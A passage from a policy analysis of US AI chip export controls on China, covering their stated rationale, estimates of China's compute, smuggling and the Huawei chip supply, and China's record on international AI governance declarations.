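The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not list getting Chinese commitments on AI among its reasons for the controls in 2022, 2023 or January 2026. It came closest to the subject in 2023, when a commenter asked for more cooperation with China to reduce the risk of war. BIS answered that the two governments already worked together in several ways to reduce tensions, and that the United States would act where Chinese policies conflicted with its security. It treated cooperation and export controls as separate matters. When Lutnick and Bessent described the controls as leverage in July 2025, they were talking about trade.

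The diffusion rule of January 2025 did link access to chips to conduct, though not to China's conduct. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes one of the rule's aims as giving buyers and countries "willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations" access to advanced models and large clusters of chips.

People outside government connected chips with AI safety earlier. In *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025), Paul Triolo, a technology analyst and critic of the controls, traces their origins to compute governance, the idea that governments can control AI development by controlling the hardware. AI safety researchers first discussed it as a way to prevent misuse by anyone, and in Triolo's account the focus moved to China in 2021 and 2022. He adds that former staff of the Center for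 Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research centre, drove the policy inside the Biden administration. Open Philanthropy, one of the centre's main donors, also funds work on AI risks. This history may explain why people sometimes take the controls for a safety measure, but it doesn't show that officials adopted the researchers' aims.

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a bargain. Democracies would limit their rivals' access to chips and chipmaking equipment, build a clear lead, and then offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that stop competing with them. Triolo expects this plan to fail. Its goal also goes well beyond an AI agreement, and Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, has a commercial interest in it. The more modest claim that a US lead would make an AI agreement more likely is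 not among BIS's stated reasons either.

### Are China's AI companies civilian?

Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, leads its work on China and technology policy. His main objection to the military rationale is that all the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian, with few or no links to the armed forces. *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, which he wrote for the Asia Society in early 2026, develops this point. He finds no evidence that any military has gained a decisive new capability from an advanced generative model. He also doubts that DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese AI start-up, does any direct work for the Chinese government. DeepSeek had only 139 engineers and researchers when it released its R1 model in January 2025.

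He makes a strong case about what the companies mainly do, but that doesn't settle who can use their products. Many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so a military laboratory can download a model without contacting the company that made it. The same chips can also serve civilian and military purposes. A cluster that trains a shopping assistant this month can train a system for recognising targets next month, and the seller would have little chance of finding out.

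Triolo replies that every military tries to use civilian technology, and that Chinese sources describe military-civil fusion as a copy of American practice. He notes that leading US AI companies openly work with the US military and intelligence services. This comparison makes China's policy look less unusual, but it also makes Chinese civilian AI seem more likely to reach the armed forces, since Chinese commanders will probably find AI models useful if American commanders do.

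The dispute is also about timing. One commenter on the 2022 rule argued that China's military relies mostly on older chips made in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security agreed that this might be true of some weapons, but said advanced chips were critical for hypersonic missiles and for the supercomputers used to design weapons. The bureau's public evidence is stronger for those uses than for language models, where it relies largely on a forecast. The lack of evidence that Triolo points to is not conclusive either, because armed forces rarely publish what their best systems can do.

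The US government has had trouble deciding which Chinese companies have military ties. According to Triolo, the Defense Department said that Alibaba, Baidu, BYD and Tencent were associated with China's armed forces, then withdrew an updated list of such companies in February 2026 under pressure from the White House.

### Do sales keep China dependent?

Lutnick's remark about addiction was a blunt version of an argument that Nvidia and some researchers at the Brookings Institution and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) also make. Programmers write AI software for a particular family of chips, and moving it to another takes time and money. While Chinese developers use Nvidia chips, their work makes Nvidia's software more useful, their purchases pay for American research, and Washington can still threaten to cut them off. If they cannot buy from Nvidia, they will improve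 Huawei's software and fund its research instead. Triolo adds that American companies learn less about China's chip industry when they have to withdraw their staff from its factories.

A commenter made part of this argument in 2023, complaining to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that the controls had helped Chinese suppliers. BIS conceded that this could happen. It said it had aimed the controls at "key gateway items" that China needed but did not make itself, a defence that weakens as Chinese products improve.

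The case for selling chips also has problems. Chinese companies can use chips sold to keep China dependent to train and run their own models as soon as the chips are installed. Sales give Washington leverage only if it is prepared to stop them, and each stop, such as the three-month ban on the H20, gives Chinese buyers another reason to look elsewhere. The strategy also requires Beijing to let its companies buy. The "paucity of orders" for the H200 that Bessent described suggests that Beijing would rather accept weaker chips for a while than remain dependent.

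Both sides of the debate over export controls have money at stake. Nvidia and AMD earn more if they can sell to China, and the US government now collects a quarter of the value of the H200s that go there. ITIF receives funding from technology companies. American AI developers benefit when Chinese competitors are short of chips. The Cairo Review essay recounts that Anthropic urged the US government in March 2025 to keep strict controls. Two months later, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited compute.

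### Does national security now include economic rivalry?

Beijing usually complains that Washington has stretched national security to cover economic competition. The day after BIS announced the first rule, China's foreign ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls to preserve its technological dominance, and the commerce ministry has made similar accusations after later rules. In an opinion article for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, Lamb (2022) discussed Sullivan's speech together with the new US National Security Strategy, which he said showed a "Cold War mentality".

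Sullivan gave the complaint some support when he described leadership in computing, biotechnology and clean energy as "a national security imperative". Biden officials used the phrase "small yard, high fence" for the resulting policy, meaning strict protection for a few critical technologies. Triolo says the yard has become very large. One of his examples is the threshold for advanced logic chips, which BIS set at the 16/14-nanometre generation in 2022, when leading factories were already producing at 7 and 5 nanometres. But a chip can be useful in a weapon long after the industry has stopped calling it advanced, so the example shows only that BIS and the industry use the word differently.

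The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) denied in 2023 that the controls were "protective trade measures". But US law makes it difficult to separate trade protection from national security, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 treats leadership in science, technology and manufacturing as a requirement of national security. A measure that protects an American industry's lead can therefore count as a security measure. Americans who know the system also disagree about this. Triolo cites Kevin Wolf, a former senior BIS official, who says export controls were not designed to maintain US technological dominance.

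The complaint has become more convincing since July 2025. Washington offered to allow H20 sales in return for a share of the revenue, which governments do not usually do when they have stopped the sale of a product because it is dangerous. Lutnick and Bessent have also described the H20 decision partly in terms of trade. Meanwhile, China has adopted much of the method it criticises. It justified its rare-earth licences on national security grounds, and Triolo describes the system Beijing is building as a "mirror image" of the American one, with its own restrictions on end uses and on companies abroad.

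## How far do the controls hold China back?

A restriction gives a government leverage only if it deprives the other side of something useful that it cannot soon replace. The chip controls do this if Chinese developers would do noticeably better with more American chips, and if China is years away from making enough of its own. The evidence for the first condition is weaker, because on most measures the best Chinese models are only four to eight months behind the best American ones. The evidence for the second is stronger. China has roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute, and Huawei, its leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power this year as Nvidia.

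### How many months behind are Chinese models?

The capability gap is how many months the best Chinese AI models trail the best US ones on a stated measure. In May 2026, Chris McGuire put it at eight months in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. McGuire led US–China AI policy at Biden's National Security Council and wants tighter controls. He gives no calculation, but the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, had just reached the same figure in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). McGuire may well have taken it from there, so the two figures are probably one estimate.

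CAISI scores models on a common scale based on the tasks they solve, and compares Chinese models with the trend among leading US ones. According to NIST, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher will solve it about ten times out of eleven.

On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, Chinese models have trailed US models by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. In a separate comparison from May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best models with published weights had been four months behind the best closed models since January. Many of the leading open models are Chinese, but that comparison doesn't separate models by country.

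Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the top American and Chinese models 2.7 per cent apart, according to Caixin Global (2026). This is consistent with a gap of several months, because a small difference in scores can take that long to close.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that even a gap in months depends on how researchers measure it. Suppose American models score 100 in January and 110 in July, and a Chinese model scores 105 in October. The Chinese model is nine months behind the last American model it beats and three months behind the first one it fails to match. A smooth line through the American scores passes 105 in April, which makes the gap six months.

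### Kimi K3 as a test

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The model beat two of the best American models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in tests of front-end coding (writing the part of a website that users see), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that it finished just behind those two on many other benchmarks.

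Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking. A week after its release, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). They tested K3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks in which a model receives a known software flaw and has to write a working attack. K3 scored 32.2 per cent, while the top US models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). K3's cyber score is less certain than the other models' scores because it is based on this benchmark alone.

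Distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers, might explain the uneven results. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and The Decoder considers the hacking results consistent with that. A distilled model could do well on familiar tasks and poorly on those where it had few good answers to copy. Kratsios works for a government competing with China, and uneven scores are weak evidence of distillation. If he is right, though, part of China's progress depends on access to American models, which chip controls do not restrict.

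Moonshot's next model, K3.1 Pro, did better. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports how well it could break into three simulated computer networks. K3.1 Pro, released in October, did about as well as an Anthropic model from June, a gap of four months. In July the institute had estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, and it thinks the July estimate has broadly held. On a broader index, K3.1 Pro is still 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

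### What do Chinese laboratories say limits them?

None of these figures isolates the effect of the controls. Chinese developers might trail for other reasons, and distillation, smuggling and rented chips all make the gap smaller than it would be under strict enforcement. The gap is also a poor measure of how many customers a company can serve, which depends heavily on compute.

McGuire writes that Chinese companies and officials have repeatedly called the controls the biggest constraint on China's AI development. IFP quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, who said before Washington restricted the H20 that the company had never been short of money and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Chinese companies and officials want the controls lifted, which gives them a reason to say this.

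Critics of the controls largely accept that limited access to compute holds China back. *Ball game's over* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, argues that the United States has lost the Chinese chip market. But it also attributes the lag in Chinese models to a shortage of compute, and expects that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and others would be delighted to have more American chips.

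### How much compute does China have?

Analysts usually count compute in H100-equivalents, so a chip with half the TPP of an H100 counts as half. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total compute and 3 per cent of the world's. These figures imply that China had about two million H100-equivalents, or roughly 9 per cent of world compute.

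ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two estimates, both about 2.8 million. It describes this figure as reliable only to within an order of magnitude, because nobody outside China knows how much compute Chinese companies smuggle or rent.

China is probably short of chips rather than places to install them. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China, against 56 gigawatts in the United States by the end of 2026. These totals include data centres for ordinary computing, and published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15. Still, they put China's capacity at over 40 per cent of America's, while China has about 9 per cent of the world's AI compute.

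### How good are Huawei's chips, and how many can it make?

Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI. That gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of about 8,000, half that of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The Ascend 950's TPP is more than three times that of the H20, so on calculating speed Huawei has already replaced the chip that Washington allowed Nvidia to sell to China in 2024.

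Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia. Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. The gap in computing power is larger because Nvidia's chips are also much faster. Huawei's chips would provide as much computing power as 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's as much as 23 million. At the upper end of Epoch AI's range, Huawei's total computing power could be as high as 6 per cent of Nvidia's.

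Epoch AI built this estimate from the supply of memory, because high-bandwidth memory is the part that Huawei finds hardest to get.

| Huawei chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
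| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

The memory in Huawei's 950PR chip is less than half as fast as that in Nvidia's H20. Huawei therefore designed the 950PR to process users' prompts, which takes a lot of calculation, and reserves its better memory for chips that generate the answers. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

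Supporters of strict controls give lower figures for Chinese production. McGuire expects China to produce about 2 per cent of the AI computing power of US firms this year. The Institute for Progress estimated in March that a million H200s would be about four times what China could make in 2026 (IFP 2026). That implies China could make about 250,000 H100-equivalents, less than a third of Epoch AI's figure for Huawei alone. Even the highest of these estimates is small compared with Nvidia's output.

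Huawei tries to compensate by connecting more chips. Its current system links 384 of them at high speed, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack, and it plans systems of 8,192. The larger systems use more power, and chips at opposite ends have to share connections that can become congested. Huawei's software is also a handicap. Epoch AI says that DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers helping on site, and went back to Nvidia chips.

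Chinese developers have since made progress in using domestic chips. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for Ascend chips, according to Brookings. In July, James (2026) reported in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* that Z.ai, a Chinese developer under US restrictions, had built a very large data centre with only Chinese chips and switched on part of it. Z.ai now runs several clusters of 10,000 Chinese chips each. If those chips are about as fast as the Ascend 950, each cluster has the computing power of about 5,000 H100s. It could train the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example in about 34 days, provided that the software worked as well as Nvidia's.

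### Smuggling

Epoch AI estimated the volume of smuggling in two ways. The first starts with the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors and journalists say went missing on the way to legitimate buyers in 2024 and 2025. It discounts this total for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scales it up, assuming that the public learns of about a quarter of such cases. The second multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by their likely sales. The two methods gave about 530,000 and 700,000, and the combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

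The first method depends heavily on two cases. Employees of the server maker Supermicro allegedly diverted $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, and the Singapore company Megaspeed allegedly imported tens of thousands more chips than its data centres contain. Together they account for nearly 90 per cent of the 282,000. The courts have not yet tested most of the allegations in Epoch AI's list.

A higher figure comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chip production and sells the data. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* on 12 November that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. The figure excludes chips that Nvidia designed to fit US rules. SemiAnalysis gave no time period or public calculation for it, and it measures electrical power, which does not convert directly into computing power. Tom's Hardware's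 *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* converted it to "up to 1.5 million" chips, which assumes one kilowatt each.

That is probably too many. Including its share of the server and cooling, an H100 takes roughly 1.4 kilowatts and a B200 roughly two. At those rates, 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.1 million H100s, or 750,000 B200s with the computing power of about 1.7 million H100s. Either result is well above Epoch AI's central estimate, but Epoch AI stopped counting at the end of 2025, and smuggling was growing quickly.

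Three weeks later, SemiAnalysis offered more evidence in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). China records 75 times more imports of Taiwanese servers, by value, than Taiwan records as exports to China. Taiwan records where a server is shipped, while China records where it was made, so servers that travel through Malaysia appear only in the Chinese figure. Many of the imported servers are ordinary ones, which anyone may sell to China. But those arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, a price typical of AI servers.

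The firm values this trade at at least $11 billion or so in 2026. If a server with eight chips costs $400,000, that would buy about 220,000 chips, or roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents if they were B200s. The calculation is rough, but the trade statistics are public, unlike the data behind the 1.5-gigawatt figure.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, no longer denies that smuggling happens. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He had never before acknowledged smuggling to China, as NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) notes. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls and blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang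 acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). His admission is credible because it harms his company, but it does not indicate which estimate is right.

### Rented chips and stockpiles

Epoch AI's totals leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips* summarises a Financial Times report that the two companies have trained their leading models in rented data centres in Singapore and Malaysia. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) mentions H20s in these centres, while Patel and colleagues write that Chinese laboratories use Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. There is no reliable public count of these chips. Brookings calls the scale of reported evasion marginal but gives no figures, and its claim is hard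 to accept given Epoch AI's estimate for smuggling alone.

The November 2026 rule on rented chips may already be having an effect. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that banks have suspended loans for related projects, and that some data-centre owners with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. They add that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

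Stockpiles have softened the effect of the controls so far, but they are running out. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the December 2024 restrictions took effect, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects them to use up this memory this year. China also has the H20 chips it bought legally before April 2025, which Epoch AI counts as around 220,000 H100-equivalents. These chips will remain usable for years, mostly for running models.

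### Why has China bought so few H200s?

According to Brookings, Nvidia had sold no H200s to Chinese companies by mid-May 2026, although Washington had approved sales to ten of them. Bessent's remark about the shortage of orders suggests sales were still low in November. Trump said China "chose not to" buy because it wanted to develop its own chips.

The choice not to buy these chips was mainly Beijing's. After Washington allowed sales of the H20 again in 2025, Chinese authorities cited security concerns and told companies not to buy it. They have not let companies order the H200 either. Chinese companies still want Nvidia chips. They rent them abroad, and buyers on the grey market have paid up to about twice the manufacturer's price. Some of the reluctance may be commercial, because a company that can rent newer chips in Malaysia has less reason to pay a 25 per cent tariff on an H200 and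 give a US agency a list of its customers.

Brookings infers Beijing's reasons from its conduct. One is that officials are prepared to accept weaker AI models for now to build a chip industry. In the early 2000s, they similarly kept Visa and Mastercard out of the domestic payment card market until a Chinese network, UnionPay, could compete. Mastercard processed its first domestic transaction in China only in 2024. Another reason is that Beijing learned from the H20 ban not to build a national industry on chips that Washington can take away. Officials also seem to care more about spreading good-enough AI through the economy than about having the best model.

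By refusing H200s, Beijing is giving up a lot of compute. The January 2026 rule could have allowed exports of up to a million H200s, according to IFP, enough to increase China's compute by about half. The Council on Foreign Relations, where McGuire works, estimates that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could produce domestically before 2028 or 2029. The refusal shows that Chinese companies' demand for a product is a poor guide to how much their government would give up to get it. If Beijing's aim is to build a domestic chip industry, it may value access to chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory more than finished chips.

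### Did the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Brookings, which discloses that it receives money from Google, argues that American restrictions created the competition they were supposed to prevent. In its account, the first Trump administration cut Huawei off from US technology in 2019, and Huawei responded by developing its own chips. In September 2023, Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, China's leading chipmaker.

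Huawei's effort therefore began more than three years before the October 2022 controls, though it still began with an American restriction. The Chinese government set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014, before either restriction. Its Made in China 2025 plan, published the following year, aimed for 70 per cent of core components and materials to be domestic by 2025. The payment-card case also suggests that Beijing would have favoured Chinese suppliers without any pressure from Washington.

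The controls gave those suppliers customers, as critics of the policy had warned. But Epoch AI finds that Chinese laboratories have only begun to help Huawei improve its products, and that they still choose Nvidia when they can. Beijing's refusal to allow purchases from Nvidia has also protected Huawei from competition since 2025, so American policy is not the only cause of Huawei's recent sales.

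Demand does not help much if factories cannot meet it, and the controls on equipment make it harder for them to do so. SMIC cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia is moving to. SMIC's next process will increase that density by only about 20 per cent. Huawei can make larger chips to compensate, but larger chips are more likely to contain a defect, so the factory has to throw more of them away.

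Huawei plans to get round the problem by stacking layers of circuits. It expects to match TSMC's future 1.4-nanometre chips by 2031, according to Brookings. Epoch AI is less impressed, because the first Ascend chip of this kind is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to ship its own stacked chips made with a much finer process.

Memory production should grow faster. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, China increases its capacity for high-bandwidth memory 18-fold by the end of 2030. Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2030. That is up to twenty times its 2026 output, but less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. The forecast assumes China will not have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. If it builds them sooner, the controls will lose much of their force earlier than Epoch AI expects.

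## What has China signed, proposed and refused in international AI governance?

Between February 2023 and November 2026, China accepted most of the multilateral texts on civilian AI that were open to it and rejected most of those on military AI. Nearly all of these texts are joint statements. Two set up regular meetings, and none requires China to change how it develops AI. US chip controls were in force the whole time, so they alone cannot explain why China signed some texts and refused others.

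### The record since 2022

The table sorts the main texts by level of commitment. The last column shows whether each text objects to technology restrictions such as export controls.

| Level | Date | Text | China | United States | Binding? | Objects to restrictions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | Feb 2023 | Military AI summit, The Hague | endorsed | endorsed | no | no |
| Statement | Oct 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | proposed | no part in it | no | yes, openly |
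| Statement | Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | signed | signed | no | no |
| Statement | Mar 2024 | UN resolution on safe and trustworthy AI | co-sponsored | proposed | no | no |
| Statement | May 2024 | Seoul ministerial statement | did not sign | signed | no | no |
| Statement | Jul 2024 | UN resolution on capacity-building | proposed | supported | no | indirectly |
| Statement | Sep 2024 | Military AI summit, Seoul | declined | endorsed | no | no |
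| Statement | Feb 2025 | Paris summit statement | signed | declined | no | no |
| Statement | Feb 2026 | Military AI summit, A Coruña | declined | declined | no | no |
| Statement | Feb 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | endorsed | endorsed | no | no |
| Dialogue | Aug 2025 | UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | accepted | accepted, later opposed the panel | no | no |
| Dialogue | Jul 2026 | World AI Cooperation Organization | proposed, signed, ratified | not a member | yes, but only on running the organisation | indirectly |
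| Rule of conduct | – | none | – | – | – | – |
| Verified limit | – | none | – | – | – | – |

China has made pledges about its conduct only in direct dealings with Washington, on nuclear weapons in 2024 and on military AI in Shenzhen.

China is missing from some initiatives because it was left out rather than because it refused to join. The G7 countries drew up their AI code of conduct among themselves, and the United States launched a network of government AI safety institutes in November 2024 without China. The table omits such cases. It also omits the American declaration on military AI, which any state may endorse but China has not.

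### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's main statement of principles, on 18 October 2023, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023). He was speaking at the Belt and Road Forum, a Beijing meeting for countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. BIS had announced its second chip rule the day before.

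Chinese officials can hardly have written so broad a text overnight, even though the timing makes the Initiative look like a reply. They had a more obvious reason to publish it in October, because the British government was about to hold the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Five days after Xi's speech, China's ambassador to the UN sent the Initiative to the Secretary-General, as the United Nations' *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023) records.

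One passage in the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is plainly about American policy. The first US chip rule was a year old by then. In the passage, China opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" and objects to "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to stop other countries developing AI. In the same paragraph, it claims equal rights to develop and use AI for every country, whatever its size or social system.

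Much of the rest could appear in a Western document. China calls for AI that always remains under human control, tests graded by risk, and systems that people can review, monitor and trace. On military AI, it asks only that countries, "especially major countries", be prudent and responsible.

The Initiative also calls on governments to make international rules gradually, by consensus, and with full respect for differences between national policies. Consensus lets any participant block a decision, so this procedure would make a strict rule hard to pass, with or without chip controls. The Initiative ends by supporting talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI.

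### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Two weeks after the second chip rule, China signed the Bletchley Declaration along with the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union. The signatories accepted that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm and agreed to work together on the risks. In his speech at the summit, China's vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, repeated the Initiative's point about equal rights.

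China took part in the ministers' meeting at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but did not sign the ministerial statement, which 27 countries and the EU signed. Ten countries and the EU, all American partners, agreed to a separate leaders' declaration. The most specific promises in Seoul came from companies. Sixteen AI developers, including China's Zhipu (now Z.ai), promised to publish thresholds for severe risks and to hold back a model if they could not keep its risks below them. No government is a party to these promises.

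At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI with around 60 other countries and organisations. This time the United States declined, and Vice-President JD Vance warned the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry. Britain also declined, saying the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

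The United States and China both accepted the New Delhi Declaration a year later. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes it as a nonbinding agreement on inclusive, human-centric AI and reports that 88 countries and organisations accepted it. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, on an Indian government information portal, gives a later total of 91. Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) lists seven pillars in the declaration, including economic growth, science, wider access to AI resources, and secure and trusted systems.

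By then the summits focused much less on catastrophic risk. A text on growth, access and respect for national sovereignty requires no concessions from China and largely matches what it had asked for in 2023. So China's decision to keep signing in 2026 doesn't show that it had become more willing to accept constraints.

### Resolutions, a panel and a dialogue at the UN

The UN General Assembly adopted its first two general resolutions on AI in 2024, both without a vote. The United States proposed the first, in March, on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, and China was among more than 120 co-sponsors. China proposed the second, in July, on helping developing countries build AI capacity, and the United States supported it. Both resolutions are non-binding recommendations and exclude military AI.

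The Chinese resolution contains a mild version of the complaint about technology barriers, in the form of a call for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment for AI. American diplomats could accept that phrase because it names no country or export control. But China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told reporters after the adoption that US technology restrictions were at odds with it.

In August 2025 the Assembly agreed, again without a vote, to create two bodies that deal only with civilian AI. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts that reviews research on AI and reports every year. Its reports may inform policy but not prescribe it. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting that any UN member can attend.

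The Trump administration soon turned against this arrangement. In September 2025 Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that Washington rejected any attempt by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with China in favour and the United States and Paraguay against.

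At the dialogue's meeting in July 2026, American officials argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Chinese officials presented their country's cheap open-source models as a public good that could reduce inequality between countries. This position appeals to China because it wins goodwill in the developing world and helps Chinese companies find users, and it involves no promise to limit anything.

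### The campaign for "peaceful uses"

China objected to technology barriers before the chip controls existed, and its objection extends beyond AI. In December 2021, ten months before the first chip rule, the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on "peaceful uses" of technology by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. The United States and its European allies voted against it. China has since submitted similar texts to the Assembly.

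China bases its argument on older arms control treaties. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons in return for keeping the right to nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. The conventions on chemical and biological weapons contain similar bargains. China concludes that a country that honours its treaty obligations should be able to buy dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. In its resolutions, China complains about undue restrictions on exports to developing countries.

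It targets the groups of supplier countries that coordinate export controls outside the UN. The Wassenaar Arrangement, for example, covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, including some chips and chipmaking machines. China is not a member. In 2004 it applied to join a similar group for missile technology, but the members did not admit it. It does belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

Western governments reply that supplier groups stop dangerous technology from spreading while allowing most trade, and that a universal right to buy would weaken these groups. China's position is harder to defend on principle because China also restricts exports, through its 2020 export control law and its rare-earth licences.

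If Chinese diplomats were already demanding an end to "undue restrictions" in 2021, the similar language about AI in the 2023 Initiative does not show that the chip rules changed their view of AI governance. But their campaign may be partly a reaction to earlier American restrictions, such as those on Huawei.

### Military AI

In 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). China endorsed the first text, a "Call to Action" agreed in The Hague that February, even though the US had imposed its chip controls four months earlier and the Dutch government had reportedly just agreed with Washington to restrict sales of chipmaking machines.

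China did not endorse the second REAIM text, the "Blueprint for Action" of September 2024. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that more than 60 countries supported the Blueprint, compared with more than 50 for the earlier Call to Action. Neither China nor the United States signed at the third summit, in Spain in February 2026. RSIS notes that every earlier REAIM text had the support of at least one of them.

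Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration at first, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The list later grew to 45 names in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration*, still without the United States or China. The text does not oppose military AI. In Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *REAIM Pathways to Action*, the signatories begin by recognising that its responsible use can contribute to peace and help protect soldiers and civilians. They then set out 20 principles, which Dawn summarises. Among other things, they affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, undertake to test their systems and train the people who use them, and agree to share information on national oversight, but only where this is consistent with national security.

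With an escape clause like that, the text would have required very little of either power. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, described the wider difficulty as a prisoner's dilemma. Every government might prefer all armed forces to show restraint, but each fears being the only one to do so. The same fear can make a government avoid signing even a weak text, in case the next one is stronger.

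China's position on autonomous weapons is similar. Since 2018 it has said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them very narrowly. To qualify, a weapon must work without any human intervention, be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately, and be able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Armed forces have little reason to want such a weapon, so a ban on these terms would leave China free to develop nearly any other autonomous weapon. In December 2023 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons with 152 votes in favour, and China abstained.

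### The World AI Cooperation Organization

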